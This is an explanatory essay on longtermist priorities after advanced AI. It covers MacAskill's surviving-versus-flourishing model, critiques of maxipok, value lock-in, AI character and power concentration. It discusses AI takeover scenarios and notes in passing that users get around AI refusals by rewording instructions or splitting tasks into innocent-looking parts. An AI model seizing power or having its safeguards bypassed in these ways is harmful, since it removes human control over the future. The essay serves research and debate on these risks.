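|---|---:|---|---|
| AI takes power and pursues worthless goals | 1 | Yes | No |
| A dictatorship rules forever and ruins most of the future | 10 | Yes | No |
| A free society survives with slightly worse values | 95 | No | Yes |

Some humans might survive an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an AI that keeps a few of us alive, as we conserve giant pandas, but creates almost nothing of value in the rest of the universe. That would be an existential catastrophe because the loss of potential is permanent and drastic. A takeover would not be an existential catastrophe if the AI built a flourishing civilization of its own, because intelligent life from Earth would keep much of its potential even though humans had lost control.

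The outcome of the second case, a world dictatorship, also depends on what happens later. A dictator could give up power, or think hard about ethics and govern well. MacAskill considers a dictator less likely to do this than an ordinary person, since people who seize power are more often cruel or psychopathic and would seldom have to hear opposing arguments. A world dictatorship would therefore greatly raise the risk of existential catastrophe without guaranteeing one.

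The third case is similar to Beckstead's toy example. An AI-enforced constitution might protect most people well but give too little weight to some group's interests, and nobody could amend it. The loss would last as long as in the other two cases, but it would be far too small to be an existential catastrophe. Using the table's figures, lowering the probability of the AI takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 to the expected value of the future, while lowering the probability of the slightly worse values by one point adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Work on the third case would therefore have to reduce the probability by about 20 times as much to do as much good.

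MacAskill uses AI takeover to argue against the view that only extinction has predictable long-run effects. After a takeover, an AI civilization would probably keep growing, so the future would not be empty. Anyone who calls the takeover a long-run disaster is therefore judging that one lasting civilization would be worse than another. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the long run.

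He makes a similar point about extinction. He thinks that if humans died out, there would be more than a 50 percent chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization and, if none did, about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50 percent, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would then be worth 75 percent less than it seems.

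The comparison with a takeover is a fair appeal to consistency, but the two judgments may not be equally reliable. An AI with arbitrary goals could be much worse than any likely human government, while the long-run difference between two human governments may be small or hard to predict. People can therefore reasonably accept that an AI takeover would be worse and still be unsure which human government would be better.

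### What people could do

MacAskill lists possible projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He warns that he has not examined them deeply and expects many to be useless or even harmful.

#### The character of AI systems

People working on AI safety often aim for AI that lets humans correct it, or for safeguards that would stop a hostile system. MacAskill thinks the long-run view makes it more important to give AI good values too. An AI with good values could give political leaders better advice while humans remained in charge. If it did take power, it might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile elsewhere.

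In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) extend this reasoning to an AI's character, which they define as the stable tendencies that guide how it behaves in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. They note that the subject has received more attention because of Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. In one of their examples, a general tells an AI to create a regiment loyal only to him. An AI trained simply to follow instructions might do it, while another might refuse and report him.

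MacAskill and Davidson also present the main objection, that competition will remove any differences between AI characters. Companies may have to build whatever customers, voters and armies want, and users can often get around an AI's refusals by changing its instructions or dividing a task into innocent-looking parts. They accept that this greatly limits what character can achieve. But customers rarely choose an AI for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis, so companies have more freedom in designing that behavior.

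Customers' preferences may be path dependent. People who are used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, while people who are used to obedient tools may resent one that refuses. Each generation of AI will also help build the next, so early habits could become entrenched, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard, but public expectations can change within decades. MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the benefit to come before superintelligence arrives, and they say only that today's choices might affect the character of superintelligence itself.

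They do not claim that AI should always do what seems ethical instead of what its user wants. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill contrasts a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, with an AI that has goals entirely of its own. He thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should fall between the two. Forethought has begun to study particular uses of AI, starting with a tentative note, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026).

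#### The legal status of digital minds

If most future minds are digital, early laws about them could affect nearly everyone who ever lives. MacAskill fears that people will get used to owning AI systems and profiting from their work, and will then refuse to give up the arrangement even if some of the systems deserve moral consideration. Companies might also train their AI systems not to ask for rights.

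Giving digital minds every human right could be a mistake too. They can copy themselves quickly, so if each had a vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and control every election. Granting generous rights too early could also make it easier for misaligned systems to take power. MacAskill does not know what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like, and he recommends starting a public discussion before either extreme becomes the norm.

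#### Who holds power

Anyone who controls the most advanced AI might be able to rule without public support. MacAskill's proposals to prevent this include training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. He would prefer that several democracies build superintelligence together, or that a single country with strong internal checks build it. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential equipment for AI chips, could use their position to keep any one government from dominating.

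Some of these measures conflict. Helping democracies build AI faster might stop an autocracy from winning, but it could also intensify an arms race and leave less time for the other measures.

#### Delaying irreversible decisions

MacAskill recommends putting off decisions when nobody knows the right answer. Governments could ban claims on resources outside the solar system until they reach an international agreement. They could also write expiry dates into major laws and treaties. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

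Slowing AI development would postpone many decisions at once, but each country might fear that its rivals would continue. MacAskill thinks the United States and China could still cooperate, because leaders on both sides would dislike sudden upheaval and could probably detect cheating. That argument is stronger for visible projects, such as power stations and chip factories, than for software improvements.

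### Objections to permanence

An AI that enforces a constitution would have to apply old concepts to a world the founders never imagined. Suppose they told it to protect majority rule, and people later learned to copy their own minds. The AI would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one person get a thousand votes. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that an AI's goals could shift when the concepts behind them change, and that its judgment might depend on how someone explained the new situation. Restarting the original mind does not remove this problem, because it too would have to learn about the new world before judging it.

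The institution could choose a safe option whenever its copies disagreed, which might be enough to prevent a disaster. But it would have to preserve a small improvement more exactly than a large one. Drift too slight to threaten the institution could still erase a reform that made the future 1 percent better.

Chance could also affect what an AI does. If 11 copies vote and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a mistaken judgment, the majority will be wrong only about once in 172,000 votes. If all 11 share the same flaw, voting does not correct it. Chance also matters before lock-in. If luck decides which group wins control, the result may last millions of years, but nobody could have predicted it well enough to improve it.

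The economist Robin Hanson raised broader doubts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and that software can last forever in principle but decays in practice. Lock-in would also require someone with stable values to have the power to impose them everywhere, and he was skeptical that one AI would suddenly overtake everyone else. He thought even a world ruler would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

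Restoring and testing saved copies partly answers the first point, since no firm can bring back its founders to check its decisions. MacAskill's later essay also relies less on a sudden takeover by one AI, because countries could lock in their own institutions or sign treaties that AI systems enforce. Aliens could limit how long lock-in lasts, but a billion years would still be long enough for Beckstead's argument.

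Efforts to choose what lasts could also make mistakes permanent. According to Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview, MacAskill opposes aiming for a specific utopia because locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors we can't yet see. In his 2022 book, he hoped humanity would first spend a long time, perhaps centuries, reflecting on what is good. He recognized a "lock-in paradox," in which people may have to lock in some institutions to stop others from locking in something worse. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to protect this reflection and limit competition might itself fix the world's values, a danger he thought MacAskill had overlooked.

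MacAskill's 2025 proposals for temporary laws and divided power reduce this danger, but someone still has to enforce the laws' expiry dates. He also suggests giving AI a good method for thinking about ethics instead of a fixed list of values. An AI with a slightly mistaken method might correct its errors, while one with slightly mistaken values would probably try to keep them. He doubts that companies will do this, because they want models that behave predictably and avoid controversy. An AI that revises its own moral views is also harder for people to control, so this approach could make a takeover more likely even though it is the best way to avoid permanent errors.

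## Whether surviving futures differ much in value

If AI can make values and institutions last, it matters how much lasting futures could differ in value. In 2013, Bostrom and Beckstead left open whether likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and his colleagues returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, arguing that humanity could easily survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved.

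### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

expected value = S × F.

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to guarantee a future of almost no value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. A value of 0 means that intelligent life from Earth makes no difference to the universe, as if it had died out. A value of 1 means a "best feasible future," one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

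MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, figures close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

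Other estimates give very different ratios:

| S | F | Gain from raising S to 1 | Gain from raising F to 1 | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The second gain is larger whenever S is higher than F. MacAskill and Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the technical supplement, guess that the shortfall in flourishing is a problem about 100 times as large as the risk of not surviving.

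A future with an F of 10 percent could still be wonderful by present standards. People who imagine utopia as today's world without its worst faults may be imagining something far below what an advanced civilization could do with billions of galaxies. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an island. A ship is more likely to reach it if the island is large, the crew navigate well, or they can send out several boats. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small and that people probably won't steer toward it.

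MacAskill and Trammell add that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent. In the badly run one, F is 1 percent and the risk is 38 percent. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they have saved has an expected value of

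0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percent,

about a fifth of the 10 percent they would have expected beforehand.

These figures measure only the size of the two problems, and Beckstead had warned that size alone is a weak reason to choose one. With S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, removing a thousandth of the risk does as much good as removing a 36,000th of the shortfall in flourishing. Whether the second is easier depends on what people can do. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority.

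### The 2025 forum debate

Participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025) had debated this choice five months earlier. They considered whether, "on the margin," it was better to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive." "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or donor would do the most good. Forum users voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement and could explain their votes.

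On the first day, five guests took part in a written discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Besides MacAskill, they were Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford; Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists; Michael St Jules, an independent researcher; and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

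#### Whose extinction

The organizers defined "our" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. MacAskill pointed out that under this definition, most AI safety work counted as improving the future, because an AI that killed every human could still build a civilization. People could therefore think that stopping such an AI was the most important task and still vote against prioritizing extinction prevention.

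The definition also led to a very wide range of estimates. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1 percent. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 percent for passing a point of no return, after which technologically capable life would never evolve again. Colbourn, who thought a hostile AI would probably have no moral value, put the chance of extinction at about 90 percent without an enforced halt to superintelligence development. Mogensen thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, because evolution might never again produce a species with a cumulative technological culture.

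William Kiely ignored the definition when he voted, and Owen Cotton-Barratt said he was unsure how to apply it to some AI takeovers, so the votes are not a simple count of how many people favored each kind of work. The explanations in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) show no consensus either, and several people said they did not know which to choose.

#### Who else will do the work

MacAskill argued that self-interest would eventually lead people to spend large sums on preventing extinction. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that killed them all. But hardly anyone has a personal interest in what happens to resources outside the solar system. Christopher Clay doubted that the government's figure reflects what the public wants, since spending per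 life varies so much between air safety and disease prevention. Toby Tremlett, who organized the discussion, added that officials designed the figure for much smaller decisions.

Tremlett was also unconvinced that anyone knew how to improve the far future except by preserving it. He worried that people a century ago might have chosen a future that he would find objectionable. Mogensen noted that extinction is permanent, while reforms may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

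MacAskill's best evidence that the work could become practical was the history of AI safety. He had once been very skeptical that anyone could reduce the risk of AI takeover, but years of research and new organizations had given people useful things to do. The precedent is encouraging, though AI safety succeeded in attracting money and talent. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best projects for improving the future but expected most additional work to be confused or doomed.

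#### Whose values

Some participants disagreed about what counts as an improvement. St Jules saw no value in creating happy people for their own sake, but he wanted those who will exist to have good lives. On his view, preventing extinction saves the billions of people it would kill, while better futures could help an astronomical number. MacAskill objected that our actions also change which people will exist, the problem Beckstead had tried to avoid with his Principle of Scale. Others feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, especially for farmed animals or digital minds, so preserving it might do harm.

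John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted this was cynical and oversimplified. Ozzie Gooen similarly worried that if utilitarians captured another 5 percent of the universe for their aims, everyone else would have 5 percent less. This is a serious objection to trying to win resources for one moral view, but it applies much less to reforms that most groups would welcome, such as better ways to settle disputes.

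A forum user, jackva, thought the debate might be counterproductive, since few projects clearly belong on only one side and the subject could alienate possible allies. Cotton-Barratt likewise thought much of the work affects both survival and what comes after it.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Better Futures* compares two problems, but a single action can make one better and the other worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore divides the effect of an action, x, into two parts:

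ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

ΔEV_x is the expected value that the action adds compared with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money. P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and under the baseline, respectively. K_x and K_b are the corresponding expected values of the future if no catastrophe happens. In the formula, a catastrophe has a value of zero.

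The first part, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second, P_x(K_x − K_b), is its trajectory impact, which comes from making futures without catastrophe better or worse. (This is the narrow sense of a trajectory change. Beckstead would have counted both parts.)

Suppose small terrorist groups become able to build biological weapons that could kill everyone. There is a 1 percent chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5 percent worse at all later times. If a future without this government or a catastrophe is worth 1, then P_b = 0.99, P_x = 1, K_b = 1 and K_x = 0.95. The two parts are

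- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

Forming the government is the right choice under maxipok because it prevents every possible extinction by terrorism, but it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

Whether forming the government is right depends on the figures and on how long authoritarian control lasts. If the terrorists had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, forming the government would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. If the risk were 1 percent but authoritarian control lasted for only a tenth of the future, the loss would be about 0.005 and forming the government would again be right. The case shows that reducing existential risk can do more harm than good if the side effects last, though it does not prove that real governments face such a choice.

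### A precise maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns it into a claim that could be true or false: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90 percent of the greatest possible total impact would have to achieve at least 88 percent of the greatest possible existential impact. The claim fails in the world-government case because refusing to form the government is the better choice overall but has no existential impact.

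The claim would hold if futures were sharply divided in the way Bostrom had suggested. Under this assumption, which the essay calls Dichotomy, the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be close to either zero or some high value, whatever we do.

The argument from Dichotomy to maxipok also assumes that people can change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and that differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between them. Under these assumptions, a reform could make a surviving future only slightly better, while preventing a catastrophe could move the world from the bad cluster to the good one. The essay accepts both assumptions but argues against Dichotomy, after considering three ways to defend it.

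#### Convergence on the best society

Bostrom remarked that many good civilizations might approach the best possible path. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might gradually improve until it achieved 90 percent, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough. On this interpretation, civilizations below 1 percent would drift toward zero.

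A society ruled by an immortal dictator could go wrong because the dictator might learn what was good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that might change his mind. Less extreme societies could go wrong in the same ways. Competition might push all societies toward one form, but people who understood these pressures could cooperate to resist them.

A better argument for convergence starts from how people spend money. Most people want comforts for themselves, but each additional comfort matters less to them than the last. Their wish to do good may not fade in the same way. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

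U = ln(x) + 0.001y,

where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. With less than 1,000 units of wealth, they spend everything on themselves, because the next unit of comfort is always worth more to them than 0.001. With a million units, they still spend only 1,000 on themselves and give the other 999,000 to good causes. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak wish to do good could therefore direct nearly all their resources.

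However, some selfish desires may never fade either. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. Many people might each want to be the richest, and so compete without limit. People who want to do good might also be wrong about what is good, and fill the universe with temples to their god.

A commenter on the EA Forum suggested a partial answer to this last point. People who want to do whatever is morally right, without being attached to a particular cause, could share evidence and arguments until they largely agreed. Someone who cares only about chickens and someone who cares only about cows would have no such reason to converge. Sharing evidence and arguments makes agreement more likely among people who aren't attached to a cause, but they could still agree on a mistake, and nobody knows how much of the future they would control.

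#### An upper limit on value

Another defense is that a near-best future might be easy to reach because there is a limit to how good any future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. To most people, this future seems to have at least a large part of the value any future could have. They would not exchange it for a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future, however good.

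In the symposium, MacAskill considered a similar utopia confined to the solar system. Civilization could perhaps reach 10²² stars. If value grew in proportion to size, a utopia around one star would have less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. On that view, people should prefer a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times as large, with a 90 percent chance of extinction, to a guarantee of the smaller one. He found that hard to accept, although he thought views that put a limit on value had serious problems too.

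Dichotomy follows only if the limit is low enough for most surviving civilizations to come near it, but high enough that we are not already near it. The limit also makes the value of our actions depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, the problem Beckstead raised with his story of the people who planted life on Earth. If the universe already contains a very large population, anything we do changes the total only slightly. The value curve is almost straight over such a small range, so our possible futures would differ in value much as they would with no limit.

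A limit on how bad a future can be is less plausible than a limit on how good it can be. If a future of constant torment became ten times as large, it would seem about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, bad futures could range from slightly to astronomically bad instead of forming a cluster. Even a one in 10²² chance of the worst outcome could then outweigh all the good that survival might bring. Extinction might then be preferable, which is clearly contrary to Maxipok.

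The commenter who thought people might come to agree by sharing arguments also doubted that such terrible futures were likely, because people whose lives were not worth living could choose to end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But the argument assumes that the victims would be free to end their lives, which farmed animals are not and digital minds might not be.

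#### Extremely good uses of resources

Even without convergence or an upper limit, futures could divide sharply in value if the best way to use resources is vastly better than the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the best possible product "valorium." If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that used its resources for anything else would achieve almost none of the enormous value it could have achieved by making valorium everywhere.

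The essay's more exact version of this claim covers all the ways future people might use resources, weighted by likelihood, except harmful uses and those nearly as good as the best. The claim is true if the remaining uses have, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of near-best uses. This does not follow merely from most *possible* arrangements of matter being worthless, just as a car factory produces cars even though most possible arrangements of metal are not cars.

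The evidence about pleasure is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. Both patterns could hold if the gains level off within each kind of experience while some kinds are far better than others.

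Readers can also test their own preferences by choosing between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral experience. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since humans did not evolve to be as happy as they could be. The essay does not settle whether this defense works, which is much harder to assess if things other than pleasure matter.

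### Divided resources and divided opinions

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes two further arguments, which apply even if one of the defenses is partly right. One is that different groups may control different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold 30 percent of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30 percent of its potential. If they hold 31 percent, it achieves about 31 percent. The result can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so a small change in who holds power when settlement begins could make a small, permanent difference. Individuals might also divide their own wealth between doing good and pleasing themselves.

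The other argument is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose the leaders in the world-government case believe there is a 50 percent chance that surviving civilizations all converge, in which case the government would do no lasting damage. The expected loss falls from 0.05 to 0.025, still more than the gain of 0.01. Forming the government would be the better choice only if they were more than 80 percent confident of convergence.

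This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy holds. If a good future were worth ten times as much in the case where it holds, preventing extinction would add

0.5 × 0.01 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055,

which is more than the expected loss of 0.025. People who are unsure about Dichotomy might therefore still have reason to act as if it were true.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers several methods of comparing value between moral theories. Some would make the stakes higher if the best uses of resources are extremely good. But those methods would also let a theory with a thousand times the stakes dominate, then one with a million times, and so on. This is the kind of fanaticism that troubled Beckstead. The essay's reply is reasonable, but it leaves the argument from uncertainty dependent on the unsolved problem of how to compare theories.

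People could also defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. The essay responds that anyone who thinks the effects of everything except extinction fade should adopt the narrower rule of maximizing the chance that civilization survives in some form. That rule would give little support to work on AI alignment, because a civilization run by hostile AI would still count as surviving.

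### Replies on behalf of maxipok

EA Forum commenters agreed with much of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* but disputed how far it counts against Bostrom. One argued that it makes no sense to call maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and is bound to give the wrong answer sometimes. It should instead be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. A few cases like the world government show that exceptions exist, but people who gave up maxipok would need practical guidance for finding something better.

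The objection holds for Bostrom's own, cautious version of maxipok. It holds less well for the stronger version, which treats existential risk as the only thing worth working on, and the commenter accepted that some people had used maxipok this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes working instead on "grand challenges," decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. But it does not show that people who followed this rule would do more good than people who followed maxipok. Those looking for grand challenges would have to estimate many small effects on the far future, and could easily get them wrong.

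#### What already counts as catastrophe

The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most of the things that could become locked in and predictably keep us from the best outcomes might reduce the future's value by more than 90 percent. Those would then be existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already be trying to prevent. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a group that uses it well and one that does not.

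This affects how to interpret MacAskill's numbers, because his model defines failing to survive much more narrowly. He and Trammell count a future as near zero only if its value differs from zero by at most 0.1 percent of the best feasible future's value. A permanent dictatorship that achieved 1 percent of the best feasible future's value would therefore count as survival.

Suppose that civilization has an 80 percent chance of surviving in this sense. Of the surviving futures, 90 percent are worth 0.01 and the other 10 percent are worth 0.91. Their average value is

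0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1,

exactly MacAskill's figure for F. Yet these futures are sharply divided, and Bostrom would probably call the poor ones existential catastrophes. By that standard, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92 percent, and maxipok would tell people to reduce it. If every surviving future were worth 0.1 instead, F would be the same but there would be no good cluster to aim for.

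A low F is therefore compatible with Dichotomy. If F is low, people should not limit themselves to preventing extinction and similar disasters. But to show that they should look beyond existential risk, MacAskill also needs evidence that many futures lie between the clusters. Divided resources are his best reason to expect this.

#### Very many groups

The commenter who had defended convergence through shared arguments also suggested that dividing resources could make futures more alike. If space had a vast number of owners, their good and bad choices would average out, and every surviving civilization would have nearly the same total value. Avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most.

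Suppose each owner has an independent 10 percent chance of using their territory well. With ten owners of equal territories, the share of space used well would typically differ from 10 percent by about 9.5 percentage points, but with 10,000 owners it would differ by only about 0.3 points. Having more owners evens out luck, but it doesn't even out causes that all the owners share. If better moral education before settlement raised each owner's chance from 10 to 11 percent, the future would become about a tenth better however many owners there were. The objection does show that changing the values of any one small group would achieve very little.

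#### What states can agree on

Another advantage of maxipok is that rivals can accept it without agreeing on what makes a future good. One commenter observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. People who pursued such goals without agreement might have to rely on drastic unilateral action.

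This is a strong reason for caution about changing who controls the future. It counts less against MacAskill's proposals for delay, such as temporary treaties and a ban on claiming distant resources, because states can agree to postpone a decision while disagreeing about the answer. In *Better Futures* he calls his goal "viatopia," a state of society from which people could guide themselves to a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. He thinks it would probably involve very low existential risk, many competing moral views and careful collective decisions. Viatopia is close to the trustworthy civilization Bostrom had recommended in his reply to Beckstead.

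### How the risk of AI takeover affects the balance

The case for improving surviving futures is strongest if survival is likely. Some estimates of the danger from AI alone are far higher than MacAskill's 20 percent for all catastrophes. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years at more than 50 percent unless people did more to prevent it. He thought many of those who favored improving surviving futures would change their minds if they accepted his estimate. Another user, poat, put the chance of doom within 20 years at about 0.5 percent. Both are personal judgments, and the thread offers little evidence for either, but the right balance between preventing extinction and improving surviving futures depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

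If S is 30 percent and F is still 10 percent, removing the risk adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the value of the future, and raising F to its maximum adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The second gain is about 4 times the first, down from 36. At the 90 percent risk that Colbourn gave in the symposium, the two problems are equally large. If F is instead 50 percent at the same risk, preventing catastrophe is the larger problem by a factor of nine. High takeover risk therefore weakens MacAskill's argument considerably, but on his low estimate of F, preventing catastrophe becomes the larger problem only if the risk is above 90 percent.

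It could also change what people should work on first. Robi Rahman suggested in the forum debate that dangerous technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after their invention, so people should work on survival first and on improving the future later. But he also noted that superintelligence might settle the world's values soon after its invention. If it did, people who waited until the danger had passed would be too late to influence those values.

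Much work on AI alignment could help with both problems, but some safeguards might reduce one while worsening the other. Suppose a government reduces the risk of takeover by placing all advanced AI under one authority, which also makes a lasting dictatorship more likely. To use invented figures, suppose S rises by five percentage points and F falls from 10 to 9 percent. The value of the future then falls from 0.08 to 0.0765 if S started at 80 percent, but rises from 0.03 to 0.0315 if S started at 30 percent.
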